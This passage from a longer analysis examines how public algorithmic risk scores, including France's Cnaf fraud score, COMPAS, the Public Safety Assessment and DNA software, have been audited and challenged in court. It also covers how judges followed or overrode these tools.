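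The French family benefits agency, Cnaf, has been much more resistant to change. Since 2011, it has used a score to help choose which households to check. The member of parliament Catherine Couturier explained in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF* that the program gives each variable a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, adds the weights, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The screener in Daniel Reyes's case uses the same kind of calculation. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net had published an analysis in November 2023, after obtaining older versions of the code. Cnaf refused to release the version in use.

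Fifteen organizations took Cnaf to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more have since joined the case. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) sets out their arguments. Cnaf calculates more than 13 million scores a month from the data of more than 32 million people, and a score goes up if the household has a low income, is out of work, or receives minimum income or disability benefits. The organizations obtained an internal Cnaf study from 2025 which, they say, acknowledges that the score has discriminatory effects. The national rights ombudsman has told the court that the discrimination is serious.

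Cnaf introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its source code on January 15. Five days later, the agency filed a brief that still defended the secrecy of the current code, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out to the court. On January 28, La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 model, which was in force when the dispute began, and had received no answer when it filed its next observations. By April, Cnaf had published every variable in both models, along with source code, according to *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report on benefit fraud controls by the ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits.

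The Défenseur des droits reports that Cnaf replaced the old model to reflect changes in the rules and a March 2025 reform that lets the agency get income data directly from employers and other bodies, so the lawsuit should not be credited with the new model. The lawsuit more plausibly explains why Cnaf published the code, which it had previously refused to do. Cnaf's April 2026 press material presented the model as a more transparent way to target checks. The plaintiffs, who want a ban, had expected a hearing that spring, but no ruling appears to have come by early December 2026.

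Publishing the code also leaves out much of how the agency selects people. Cnaf describes the score as an aid to staff, because a person has to start each check. But according to the Défenseur des droits, national instructions require staff to fully check the files that the model selects, with a home visit for the highest scores. In practice, local managers use their own criteria to choose which high-scoring files get a visit and do not report their choices to Cnaf, so an outsider with the code could reproduce a household's score and still not know why an inspector visited. The model accounts for only 6.5 percent of document checks and visits combined, but for nearly 52 percent (about 47,000) of the 91,000 visits in 2024.

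Cnaf (2025) published the minutes of an ethics working group in which its own advisers warned of a "real risk" that the process counts as an automated decision if the score in effect decides the outcome. They also said the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks.

According to the ethics committee's minutes (Cnaf, 2025), when a household reports on at least two quarterly forms that its income was €150 lower than the stated figure, the likelihood that it falls into the group the model is meant to identify rises 2.9 times. The committee heard that such reports are rare and usually wrong, so the pattern may be statistically sound. But a household whose stated income really is wrong would have to weigh correcting it against a higher chance of being investigated. An audit that tested only for differences by sex or nationality would miss this.

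In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions audited its own tool and kept using it. The tool flags applications for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's fairness analysis under freedom of information law, and the *Guardian* reported on it in December 2024. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for race or sex. It also withheld details that would have shown which groups fared worse, so a claimant could not tell whether her age might have helped or hurt her application.

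The department answered that a member of staff always makes the final decision and that it saw no immediate cause for concern. That reply deserves some skepticism, because reviewers see only the applications that the tool flags. They can clear people who did nothing wrong, but even if they made no mistakes, the groups that the tool flags too often would still face more delay and questioning.

### An audit that the agency accepted

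The strongest example of change comes from the U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In January 2023 Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues published *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. Working with Treasury Department economists gave them access to confidential records of about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

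Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers. Poverty alone could not explain it, because the agency also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. In the researchers' simulations, the agency selected fewer Black claimants when it looked for the largest amounts of unpaid tax. In practice, it had looked for wrongly claimed credits, which concentrated its audits on returns where mistakes were common but often small.

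Someone could point to a design choice here, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had predicted. The simulations also relied on the tax agency's research audits of a random sample of returns, and most agencies have no equivalent. From these audits, the researchers knew how much tax people owed across the population, including people the selection program would have ignored. Without that sample, they could have measured the gap in audit rates but would have struggled to say whether a different rule would do better.

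In May 2023 the agency's commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that its own initial research supported the finding. In September he announced that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits, and would test changes to how it selected returns. This was a substantive response within nine months, but it is not evidence that the racial gap closed. Outsiders cannot check that from public data, and the next researchers would need the agency to grant them access again.

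The agency also lost little by agreeing, because the study proposed a rule that would be fairer and find more unpaid tax. By contrast, Cnaf's critics ask it to give up a tool that it thinks recovers money, and Northpointe's critics were attacking its main product.

### Could the same auditors have examined people?

Auditors can study officials too, but they usually need more data and an office that happens to assign cases in a way that allows fair comparison. In bail decisions, nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so auditors can't easily tell whether a judge who detains more Black defendants than white ones is applying a harsher standard or facing different cases.

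Near-random assignment helps with both problems. Suppose a courthouse gives two judges 100 similar defendants each. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 9 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 6 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, then 3 of the 10 extra people she releases miss court, or 30 percent. An auditor can use that rate to estimate how often some of the defendants the strict judge jails would miss court if released. The auditor can then repeat the comparison for each race to look for signs that judges require Black defendants to be lower-risk than others before releasing them.

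In practice, the comparison needs many more cases, since a difference of 3 missed dates could easily be chance. Economists have made it for bail in New York City because the courts there handle so many cases and assign judges almost at random. They could not make it in a small county, or in an office where the supervisor gives the hardest cases to the most experienced caseworker.

ProPublica did not need random assignment because COMPAS had recorded a prediction for each defendant, whatever the judge then did. This helps auditors, but the reporters still depended on outcomes, and a defendant in jail has few opportunities to be arrested again. Some of the advantage comes from writing a prediction down, which officials could do without software. If judges had to record "high risk" or "low risk" before each bail decision, an auditor could calculate their false positive rates in the same way.

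Software's advantage over human decision-makers is clearer when auditors have access to the model. Lighthouse Reports could test Rotterdam's score on made-up people, and the tax researchers could try selection rules that the agency had never used. Auditors can't rerun ten years of a judge's decisions to see how they would change if the judge had a different aim.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that tools are easier to audit than officials when a public body holds the records and somebody can make it release them. In almost every case here, a newsroom, a charity or a group of academics did this, and most spent months or years on it. Reporters could audit COMPAS even though its formula was privately owned, because a sheriff had the scores. If only a private company had held the scores, the reporters would have had no records law to use. Public ownership did not guarantee access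 either, as SyRI and Cnaf's years of refusals show.

### What a finding about a group does for one person

None of these audits seems to have reversed a decision about a particular person, partly because their findings are statistical. Suppose a defendant from Group A in the table has a high-risk label. She can learn from the audit that 20 of the 50 people with that label will have no new arrest, but her lawyer can't learn from it whether she is one of the 20. In Huang and Grote's terms, this might be enough to trigger a review but would not be enough to overturn the result.

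Events sometimes prove a prediction wrong, but usually too late to help. ProPublica opened its article with two examples. Brisha Borden, a Black teenager with a high-risk score, had no new charges two years later, but the judge had already set her bail by the time this was known. Vernon Prater, a white man with a low score, went on to break into a warehouse and was sentenced to eight years in prison.

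American law adds an obstacle. In *McCleskey*, the Supreme Court held that statistics showing racial disparities in sentencing did not prove discrimination in the prisoner's own case, and a defendant who cited ProPublica's figures to overturn a sentence would face the same reasoning.

A person selected by a fraud score or for a tax audit may have no decision to appeal. Since 2016, French law has required agencies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to an individual decision about them. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the member of parliament Paula Forteza asked the government how Cnaf was applying this duty. But the agency uses the score to choose whom to investigate, and decides about money later, based on what the inspector finds. If a mother is selected for a bad reason and her file turns out to be correct, she has been through a home visit but has no decision to overturn.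 If the inspector finds that she was overpaid by €900, she will generally owe that money even if the agency selected her unfairly.

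## Can a defendant see and test the score?

Unlike families flagged by a fraud score, criminal defendants usually have a decision to challenge, a judge to hear the challenge and a lawyer to make it. Their difficulty is getting evidence. Courts have generally let defendants see the score and check some of the answers behind it, but have seldom let anyone check how the tool calculated the score from those answers.

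### What a test of the score requires

In the invented case of Daniel Reyes, the county's tool estimated a 60 percent chance that he would miss court, and it recommended detention for any defendant above 50 percent. To test that result fully, he would need the answers entered about him, the weights, the cut-off, the comparison group and the validation data.

The easiest answers to check are factual, such as the missed court date that Reyes hopes to disprove with jail records. Opinions are harder to check. *Ideological Testing* (O'Leary, 2025) quotes a question from a West Virginia presentence report form, "How do you feel about the police that arrested you?" If an officer misjudged the defendant's reply, no record could prove it.

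The weights show which errors are worth pursuing. Suppose the file also lists a conviction that belongs to someone else. Removing it lowers Reyes's probability only to 52 percent, so the tool still recommends detention. Removing the missed court date lowers it to 40 percent, which is enough to change the recommendation. A lawyer with only one free hour should therefore work on the jail records, but without the weights she would have to guess. The cut-off also matters, because if it were 55 percent, either correction would be enough.

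Some tools report a rank instead of a probability, so the score depends on the comparison group. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10 by comparing them with offender records from several jurisdictions. A defendant whose raw total is higher than 75 percent of the totals in a national sample would get an 8. If his total is higher than only 45 percent of those in his own county, a local comparison would give him a 5.

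Validation data record what happened to people after the tool scored them. If 100 local defendants had the same estimated 60 percent chance of missing court as Reyes and only 35 missed it, the tool overstates the risk locally. This would weaken the case for detaining him, though it would not show whether he would miss court.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, worked out how much one answer mattered to his COMPAS score without seeing any of the tool's weights. At 16 he had taken part in an armed robbery in which an employee died. By July 2016 he had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, but the parole board turned him down, partly because of his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Washington Monthly reported that his evaluator had answered "yes" to question 19, about "notable disciplinary issues".

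Other prisoners showed Rodríguez their results. One man's answers matched Rodríguez's except on question 19. When another man was reassessed, only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1.

Rodríguez complained, and in September a staff member wrote to him that the answer should change and that the original assessment must not go back to the board. No new assessment came, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he faced the board with the same high score, but the commissioners released him anyway.

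Rebecca Wexler, the critic of trade secret claims, wrote the article after Rodríguez asked her for help, so it is an advocate's account. But it quotes the staff member's letter, so Rodríguez's word is not the only evidence of the admission of error.

Because the weights were secret, Rodríguez had to rely on other prisoners' paperwork to investigate his score. But secrecy does not explain why the wrong answer stayed on his form. Once staff had conceded the mistake, he needed someone with a duty to redo the form. Published weights would have saved him much of the investigation, but might still have left him with the same score. He succeeded because the commissioners were free to look past it. In Eric Loomis's case, that same freedom made the score harder to challenge.

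### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the dropped charges at sentencing. His COMPAS report rated him high-risk on all three of its scales.

The presentence report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still cited the scores as sentencing factors. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

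In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis made three due process arguments to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, that the judge had sentenced him partly on data about groups instead of on his own character and conduct, and that the tool took his sex into account.

Precedent gave the first argument some support. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court found that a judge violated due process by basing a death sentence partly on information the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. Wisconsin's court of appeals later held that judges could not categorically refuse to show defendants their presentence reports.

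The Wisconsin justices found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the COMPAS report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including the number of times police had arrested him (12), and he could dispute any wrong answers. He could also argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate. This is a good answer to a complaint about hidden inputs, but Loomis objected to the secrecy of how COMPAS weighted them, and confirming that 12 was correct would not show him how much those arrests had raised his score.

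Secrecy also made it harder to settle how the tool used sex. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared men only with other men. The court never established which was true. It held that using sex promoted accuracy and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on sex. Loomis had brought no equal protection claim, which might have required the court to look more closely.

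Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Over her dissent, the court had also refused a brief in which Northpointe offered to discuss the tool's history and accuracy.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set limits for future cases. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

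Besides the notice about minority offenders, the court required written warnings that:

- the vendor has kept the weights and the scoring method secret;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the developer designed it for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

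A judge who reads these warnings may give the score less weight, which would help the defendant. But the warnings give him no new evidence, and he learns from the first only that he cannot have it. Studies from other states were little help because they conflicted. A 2007 report for California's prisons found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a second report in 2010 called COMPAS reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. Local studies are possible. A jail in New Mexico commissioned one, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), which was drafted in January.

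The score's advisory status hurt Loomis's appeal the most. At a later hearing, the trial judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. If so, an error in the score could not have affected the sentence. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The justices concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight", even though he had listed it among his reasons for refusing probation.

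Several factors supported Loomis's sentence, and he did not call them insufficient, but almost any defendant could lose the same way. The limits bar a judge from treating the score as decisive, so a careful judge will say that it was not, and an appeals court can then find any error harmless. Only the judge knows how much the score counted, and he gives his account after someone has challenged it.

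### Where courts ordered disclosure

John Keith Walls had more success challenging his score, which had a definite legal effect. Kansas courts could place people on a stricter form of probation, supervised by community corrections, only if an assessment called the LSI-R rated them at least moderate-risk. Walls was rated high-risk. He objected that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem, and asked to see the assessment. He was given only the cover page, which listed numerical totals under general headings.

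The trial judge withheld the assessment from Walls, reasoning that the law entitled him to "diagnostic" reports and that only a medical provider could produce one. The Kansas Court of Appeals rejected this reading in *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017). It held that the assessment was part of the presentence report, which the defense had a right to see, and that withholding it also violated due process because Walls could not challenge information that the judge had to use. The court vacated the sentence and ordered a new sentencing, to be held after Walls had seen the questions, his answers and the points for each.

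This was only a partial defeat for trade secrets, because Walls had not asked for proprietary material and the court expressly excluded it from the order. The court also marked the opinion as not for publication, which limits its value as precedent. Walls would still learn from the points for each answer roughly what Loomis had wanted to know, at least about his own form.

The fullest access came in a civil lawsuit, *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The plaintiffs, who were serving life sentences for crimes they committed as minors, argued that the state parole board used COMPAS without knowing how it treated youth. One of them, L'Mani Delima, had been convicted at 13 and denied parole three times. He was 26 and had a high score for violence.

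The court ordered Northpointe to hand over the comparison data and regression models for two of its scales. The models contain the inputs that predict reoffending. Only eight named lawyers could see the material. They needed an expert to make sense of it and chose Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who had said that Northpointe should go out of business. Northpointe objected, saying that giving her access would threaten its existence. The judge answered that Rudin had never worked for a competitor, had sworn to obey the confidentiality orders and faced sanctions if she broke them.

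Under the conditions set for her, Northpointe would supply the materials on paper, and she could not copy, scan or "manipulate" them or use them in any other project. Depending on how one reads "manipulate", she may have been able to read the formula but not run the data through a computer, and running the data is most of what a statistician would want to do. The order decided only who could see the evidence, not whether the board's use of the tool was constitutional.

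| | Answers | Weights | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | 21 questions and answers | No | Knew only that it was a national sample |
| Rodríguez | His own and some other prisoners' | Inferred the effect of one answer | No |
| Walls, after his appeal | All | Points for each of his answers | Not part of the order |
| Lawyers and expert in *Flores* | Not in dispute | Models for two scales | Yes, under strict conditions |

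The contrast between Loomis and Walls suggests that defendants have a better claim to see a score when the law makes it decisive. But access helps only if there is something to correct. ProPublica reported that a Louisiana law pushed by Governor Jeff Landry lets an algorithm, TIGER, keep thousands of prisoners from early release. TIGER uses facts about the past that prisoners cannot change, and it does not count their efforts at rehabilitation. A prisoner with an accurate file could see every answer and weight and still find no error, so he would have to challenge the law itself.

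### Do published weights help?

Anyone can read the weights of a public point scale, so a lawyer can rescore her client's form before the hearing, as Reyes's lawyer did.

Tools that governments get for free can be secret too. A nonprofit foundation gave San Francisco's court the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, under an agreement that barred the court from disclosing any information about the tool. According to *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*, two law professors, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, uncovered the agreement while filing 42 records requests in 23 states about six tools, including this one. The foundation has since published the tool's factors and weights.

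Nobody seems to have counted successful challenges before and after a tool's weights became public, so it remains unproven that publication leads to more of them. Publication should at least make arithmetic errors and wrong answers easier to find, but its effect on outcomes is probably modest. A bail hearing that lasts a few minutes leaves little time to rescore a form, and a judge who reads a corrected score may still detain the defendant for other reasons. Published weights would not have changed the finding that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score.

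### What access to DNA software produced

Defendants have pressed hardest for disclosure of software that links them to DNA from a crime scene. The dispute over its secrecy is much the same as the one over risk scores. When a sample mixes several people's DNA, the software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sample if the defendant contributed to it, divided by the probability if an unrelated person did instead. If those probabilities are 1 in 50 and 1 in 50 million, the ratio is one million.

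In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), prosecutors had used TrueAllele to link Pickett to a fatal shooting in Jersey City. The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the source code. The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed that decision and allowed an independent expert to examine the code, under a protective order, before a hearing on whether the evidence was admissible. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) welcomed the ruling. The clinic had represented the nonprofit Upturn (2020), which argued to the court that programming can introduce fatal flaws even when the underlying science is sound.

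In a filing publicized by TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. They argued that "science means testing" and that testing, not code review, had exposed the known problems in two other DNA programs, New York City's FST and STRmix. STRmix's developers also disputed what the court had heard about their product in a published note (STRmix, 2021).

Testing is the better way to find out how often a program gets ordinary samples right, but it can miss rare faults. If a program mishandles one kind of sample that turns up once in 500 cases, a validation study with 300 samples has about a 55 percent chance of including no samples of that kind. Someone who reads the code might see the faulty instruction, but would then need to run the program to learn how much it matters.

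New York City's program is the best evidence for letting defendants review the code. The city's medical examiner developed the program with public money but fought for years to keep its code secret. A federal judge ordered the code released to one defendant in 2016, and his experts soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors, Washington Monthly reported. Their discovery casts doubt on the prosecutors' claim that testing had found the problems.

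A more recent case shows that defendants may not make full use of a chance to inspect. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a man accused of killing four relatives asked the New Jersey Superior Court to exclude DNA results from the program STRmix. His computer scientists testified that the program could not be called reliable without a comprehensive review. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge observed that none of them had completed such a review, and he admitted the evidence. The State's brief added that most of the defense experts had never tried the software. Cost may be part of the reason, since a full review takes specialists a long time. Without a completed review, the defense was left arguing about what one might find.

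Reviewing courts also tend to rely on earlier rulings that accepted the same method, but a 2026 decision may weaken that habit in New Jersey. The state's highest court ordered a full hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence and held that a century of judicial acceptance was not enough, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*. The ruling did not concern software, but a defendant challenging a DNA program that many courts have approved could make the same argument.

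### The reasons for secrecy

Vendors mainly argue that disclosure would ruin them. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, has told courts that rivals could use the source code to copy the secrets that keep his company solvent. STRmix is a useful test of this argument because its makers offer defendants the code under a protective order and claimed 54 percent of the U.S. market in 2017. Its developer John Buckleton credited the business's success to training and support. The comparison is imperfect because two government laboratories, in New Zealand and Australia, created STRmix and may bear the risk of disclosure more easily than a private company would.

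Even if Perlin is right about the danger from competitors, that alone does not justify refusing access to a defendant's expert. Courts hearing patent disputes often order companies to show their source code to the other side under confidentiality rules. The judge in *Flores* called such orders routine and noted that a leak would cost Northpointe money, for which a court could compensate it. Leaks remain possible, and a vendor with only one valuable product has more to lose than a large firm. But defendants have their liberty at stake, and courts have offered no convincing reason to give them less access than a company gets in a patent suit.

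Some judges worry that vendors will stop cooperating with prosecutors if they have to disclose their code. In Pennsylvania, a judge refused to give Michael Robinson the TrueAllele code in his death penalty case, partly because its developer, Mark Perlin, might then decline to testify, which would handicap the prosecution. A jury acquitted Robinson anyway. This reasoning makes the defendant, rather than the state, bear the consequences of the state's choice of supplier. A state could avoid the problem by refusing to buy tools whose makers will not allow inspection.

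Agencies that investigate fraud have a better reason for secrecy, because people who know the rules can evade them. That reason is weak for most risk scores. According to Northpointe's own guide, the COMPAS risk scales rest largely on criminal history, which a defendant cannot change after learning how much it counts.

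## What judges did when they could override the score

A defendant who gets a mistake in his risk score corrected still has to persuade a judge who is free to ignore the score. A judge who overrides it can protect him from a bad prediction or deprive him of the benefit of a good one. Green doubts that officials can reliably tell the difference. Studies of bail and sentencing mostly support that doubt for the average judge, although officials in one Wisconsin county made fewer mistakes than the tool would have made alone.

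### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Researchers have run randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the bail tool that San Francisco's court once had to keep confidential. Dozens of American jurisdictions now give it to judges. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. Its developers derived the weights from a dataset of 750,000 observations, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, says they appear to have rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

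The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violence. A second formula, the Decision-Making Framework, turns these into a recommendation about release, bail and supervision. Each jurisdiction sets its own framework to fit its laws, resources and tolerance for risk.

Suppose, with invented weights, that a recent missed court date adds 2 points, and a pending charge and an earlier conviction add 1 each. A defendant with all three has 4 points, which a conversion table turns into a 4 on the six-point scale. One county's framework might recommend release with monthly check-ins for a 4, while a county with no staff to run check-ins might recommend cash bail for the same person.

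The recommendation therefore combines a prediction with a policy, and a judge who overrides it may be rejecting either. In Kentucky the policy differed sharply from what judges had been doing. The state had its own checklist, which gave defendants up to 24 points, and judges were already told whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, under a new law, the recommendation became release without money bail for everyone below 14 points. That covered 90 percent of cases, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice. A Kentucky judge who required money from someone with 10 points might have accepted the prediction but thought the legislature too lenient.

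### How far the recommendation moved judges

Counting overrides exaggerates how often judges reject a tool's advice, because judges who never see the recommendation also make decisions that differ from it in many cases. Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) measured how often this happens by withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, officials called commissioners decide bail at a first hearing. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA in a random half of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 of these cases. In four Utah counties, judges received the PSA for randomly chosen defendants. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests there. The table gives the share of cases in which the official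 did what the tool recommended, calculated from the two papers' figures. A signature bond is release without a deposit.

| | Official saw the recommendation | Official did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, signature bond recommended | 89% | 85% |
| Dane County, cash bail recommended | 52% | 43% |
| Utah, release recommended | 28% | 20% |
| Utah, release not recommended | 84% | 85% |

In Dane County as a whole, commissioners agreed with the tool in 70 percent of cases when they had not seen its recommendation and in 76 percent when they had. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 percent as the rate at which judges followed the tool, but in the trial's counts that is the rate of agreement when commissioners had not seen the recommendation.

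The trial judge in *Loomis* said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Given these figures, such a claim is probably true in most cases but false in some, and a defendant has no way to find out whether it is true in his.

Kentucky's reform shows that a recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information. Judges heard the same risk levels before and after June 2011, and only the recommendation was new. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which the recommendation covered, with high-risk cases, which it did not. Lenient bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points in the covered cases. But if the rate of lenient bail in those cases was initially near the overall rate of 32 percent, judges still required money in roughly half of them.

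Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges political cover. If someone they released committed a violent crime, they could point out that the legislature had recommended release. The data fit this account but don't show the judges' motives, and some judges may simply have deferred to a new statute. The sociologist Sino Esthappan's interviews with judges also suggest that a score can serve as cover, because judges cited scores selectively. Feiner (2024) wrote about pretrial scores under the headline *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want*. If judges often cite scores selectively, a defendant may hear about his score only when it counts against him.

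In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for nonviolent felony sentencing. The sentencing commission set a cut-off meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of offenders, and recommended that judges divert them from prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Judges were 6 percentage points less likely to lock up those just below, and gave them sentences about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion, and they appeared to use the scores less as the years passed.

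These results are evidence against widespread automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice when other information should count. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and find no evidence of over-reliance. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* attributes the tools' small effect on detention to judges frequently ignoring them.

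Judges who often disregard good advice can still fail to notice when a recommendation is wrong, though. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which staff made arithmetic mistakes when calculating the sentence recommended by guidelines. Judges' actual sentences moved in the direction of the mistake. This is the closest evidence on whether judges would catch an error like the false missed court date on Daniel Reyes's file. It suggests that many would not, and that his lawyer would have to. The PSA's printout at least helps with that, since it lists the nine inputs and the events in the person's record that produced them.

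### Were the judges right to disagree?

The best evidence against overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which compared each bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with the local tool, holding the release rate the same. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 11 would have done so had she released the 70 with the lowest scores, her overrides added two cases of misconduct without freeing anyone extra.

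Some of those 70 low scorers would be people she had detained. The researchers used the records of more lenient judges to estimate how these people would have behaved if released. Economists have made the same kind of comparison for bail in New York City.

They found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

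The other 10 percent did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from information the tool lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money troubles, while the less skilled put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

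So some overrides do correct the tool's mistakes. But defendants cannot choose their judge, and skill was hard to predict from a judge's background. Skilled and less skilled judges had similar politics and years of experience. The one notable difference was that the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

In Dane County, the tool performed worse than the officials. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as an error if a commissioner gives a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or requires cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The second kind of error can't be observed in any single case, but a randomized trial can show whether it became more common.

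In a hypothetical example, 2,000 people are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, so each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave on a signature bond. Without the tool, commissioners give signature bonds to 700 people in the first group, of whom 500 behave and 200 do not. With the tool, they give bonds to 660 people in the second group, of whom 475 behave and 185 do not. The tool prevents 15 bad releases, but it also makes 25 more people post cash when they would have behaved without doing so. It therefore causes ten more errors than it prevents, which can be calculated without identifying the people affected.

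In the trial, seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the commissioners' error rate. The researchers estimated that following the tool in every case would have significantly increased errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, and would have tended to impose cash bail on more people who did not need it.

The two studies measure different things, which explains much of the conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the tool to the same number of releases as the judge and tested how well it ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as Dane County had written them, including the cut-off. The tool recommended cash bail in 36 percent of their cases, while commissioners who had not seen it required cash in 25 percent. A tool that ranks people well can still make poor recommendations if the county sets its cut-off too low.

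In Utah, by contrast, the PSA recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants, while judges who had not seen it released only 18 percent. Recommendations based on the same scores were harsher than officials' decisions in Dane County and far more lenient than those in Utah, so "needlessly harsh" describes Dane County's framework better than the PSA itself.

The cut-off may not be the full explanation. In the trial's summary for the county, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), Griffin, Danser and colleagues found that people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The PSA may therefore also have ranked people poorly in Dane County. Angelova and colleagues studied a different tool in a different city, and a tool that is accurate in one place may not be accurate in another.

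Griffin and colleagues also report no change in new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the tool and 27 percent without it. These results are weaker evidence about the tool than they seem. With rates near 30 percent and about 950 cases in each group, as in the data that Ben-Michael and colleagues used, a difference would have to reach roughly 4 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The recommendation changed only about 6 decisions in 100, so it could hardly have produced a difference that large.

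Bail itself may not work, which is another reason for the null result and a more troubling one for defendants. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction would barely help, and many people who had to post cash had a stronger complaint against the bail system than against the score or the override.

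The case for trusting algorithms over judges has relied heavily on simulations. In the best known, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Jon Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors estimated in 2018 that a machine-learning tool could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. Those estimates assume that courts follow the tool's recommendations, which no court in any of these studies did consistently. The simulated tool was also more sophisticated than the simple point scales most courts use.

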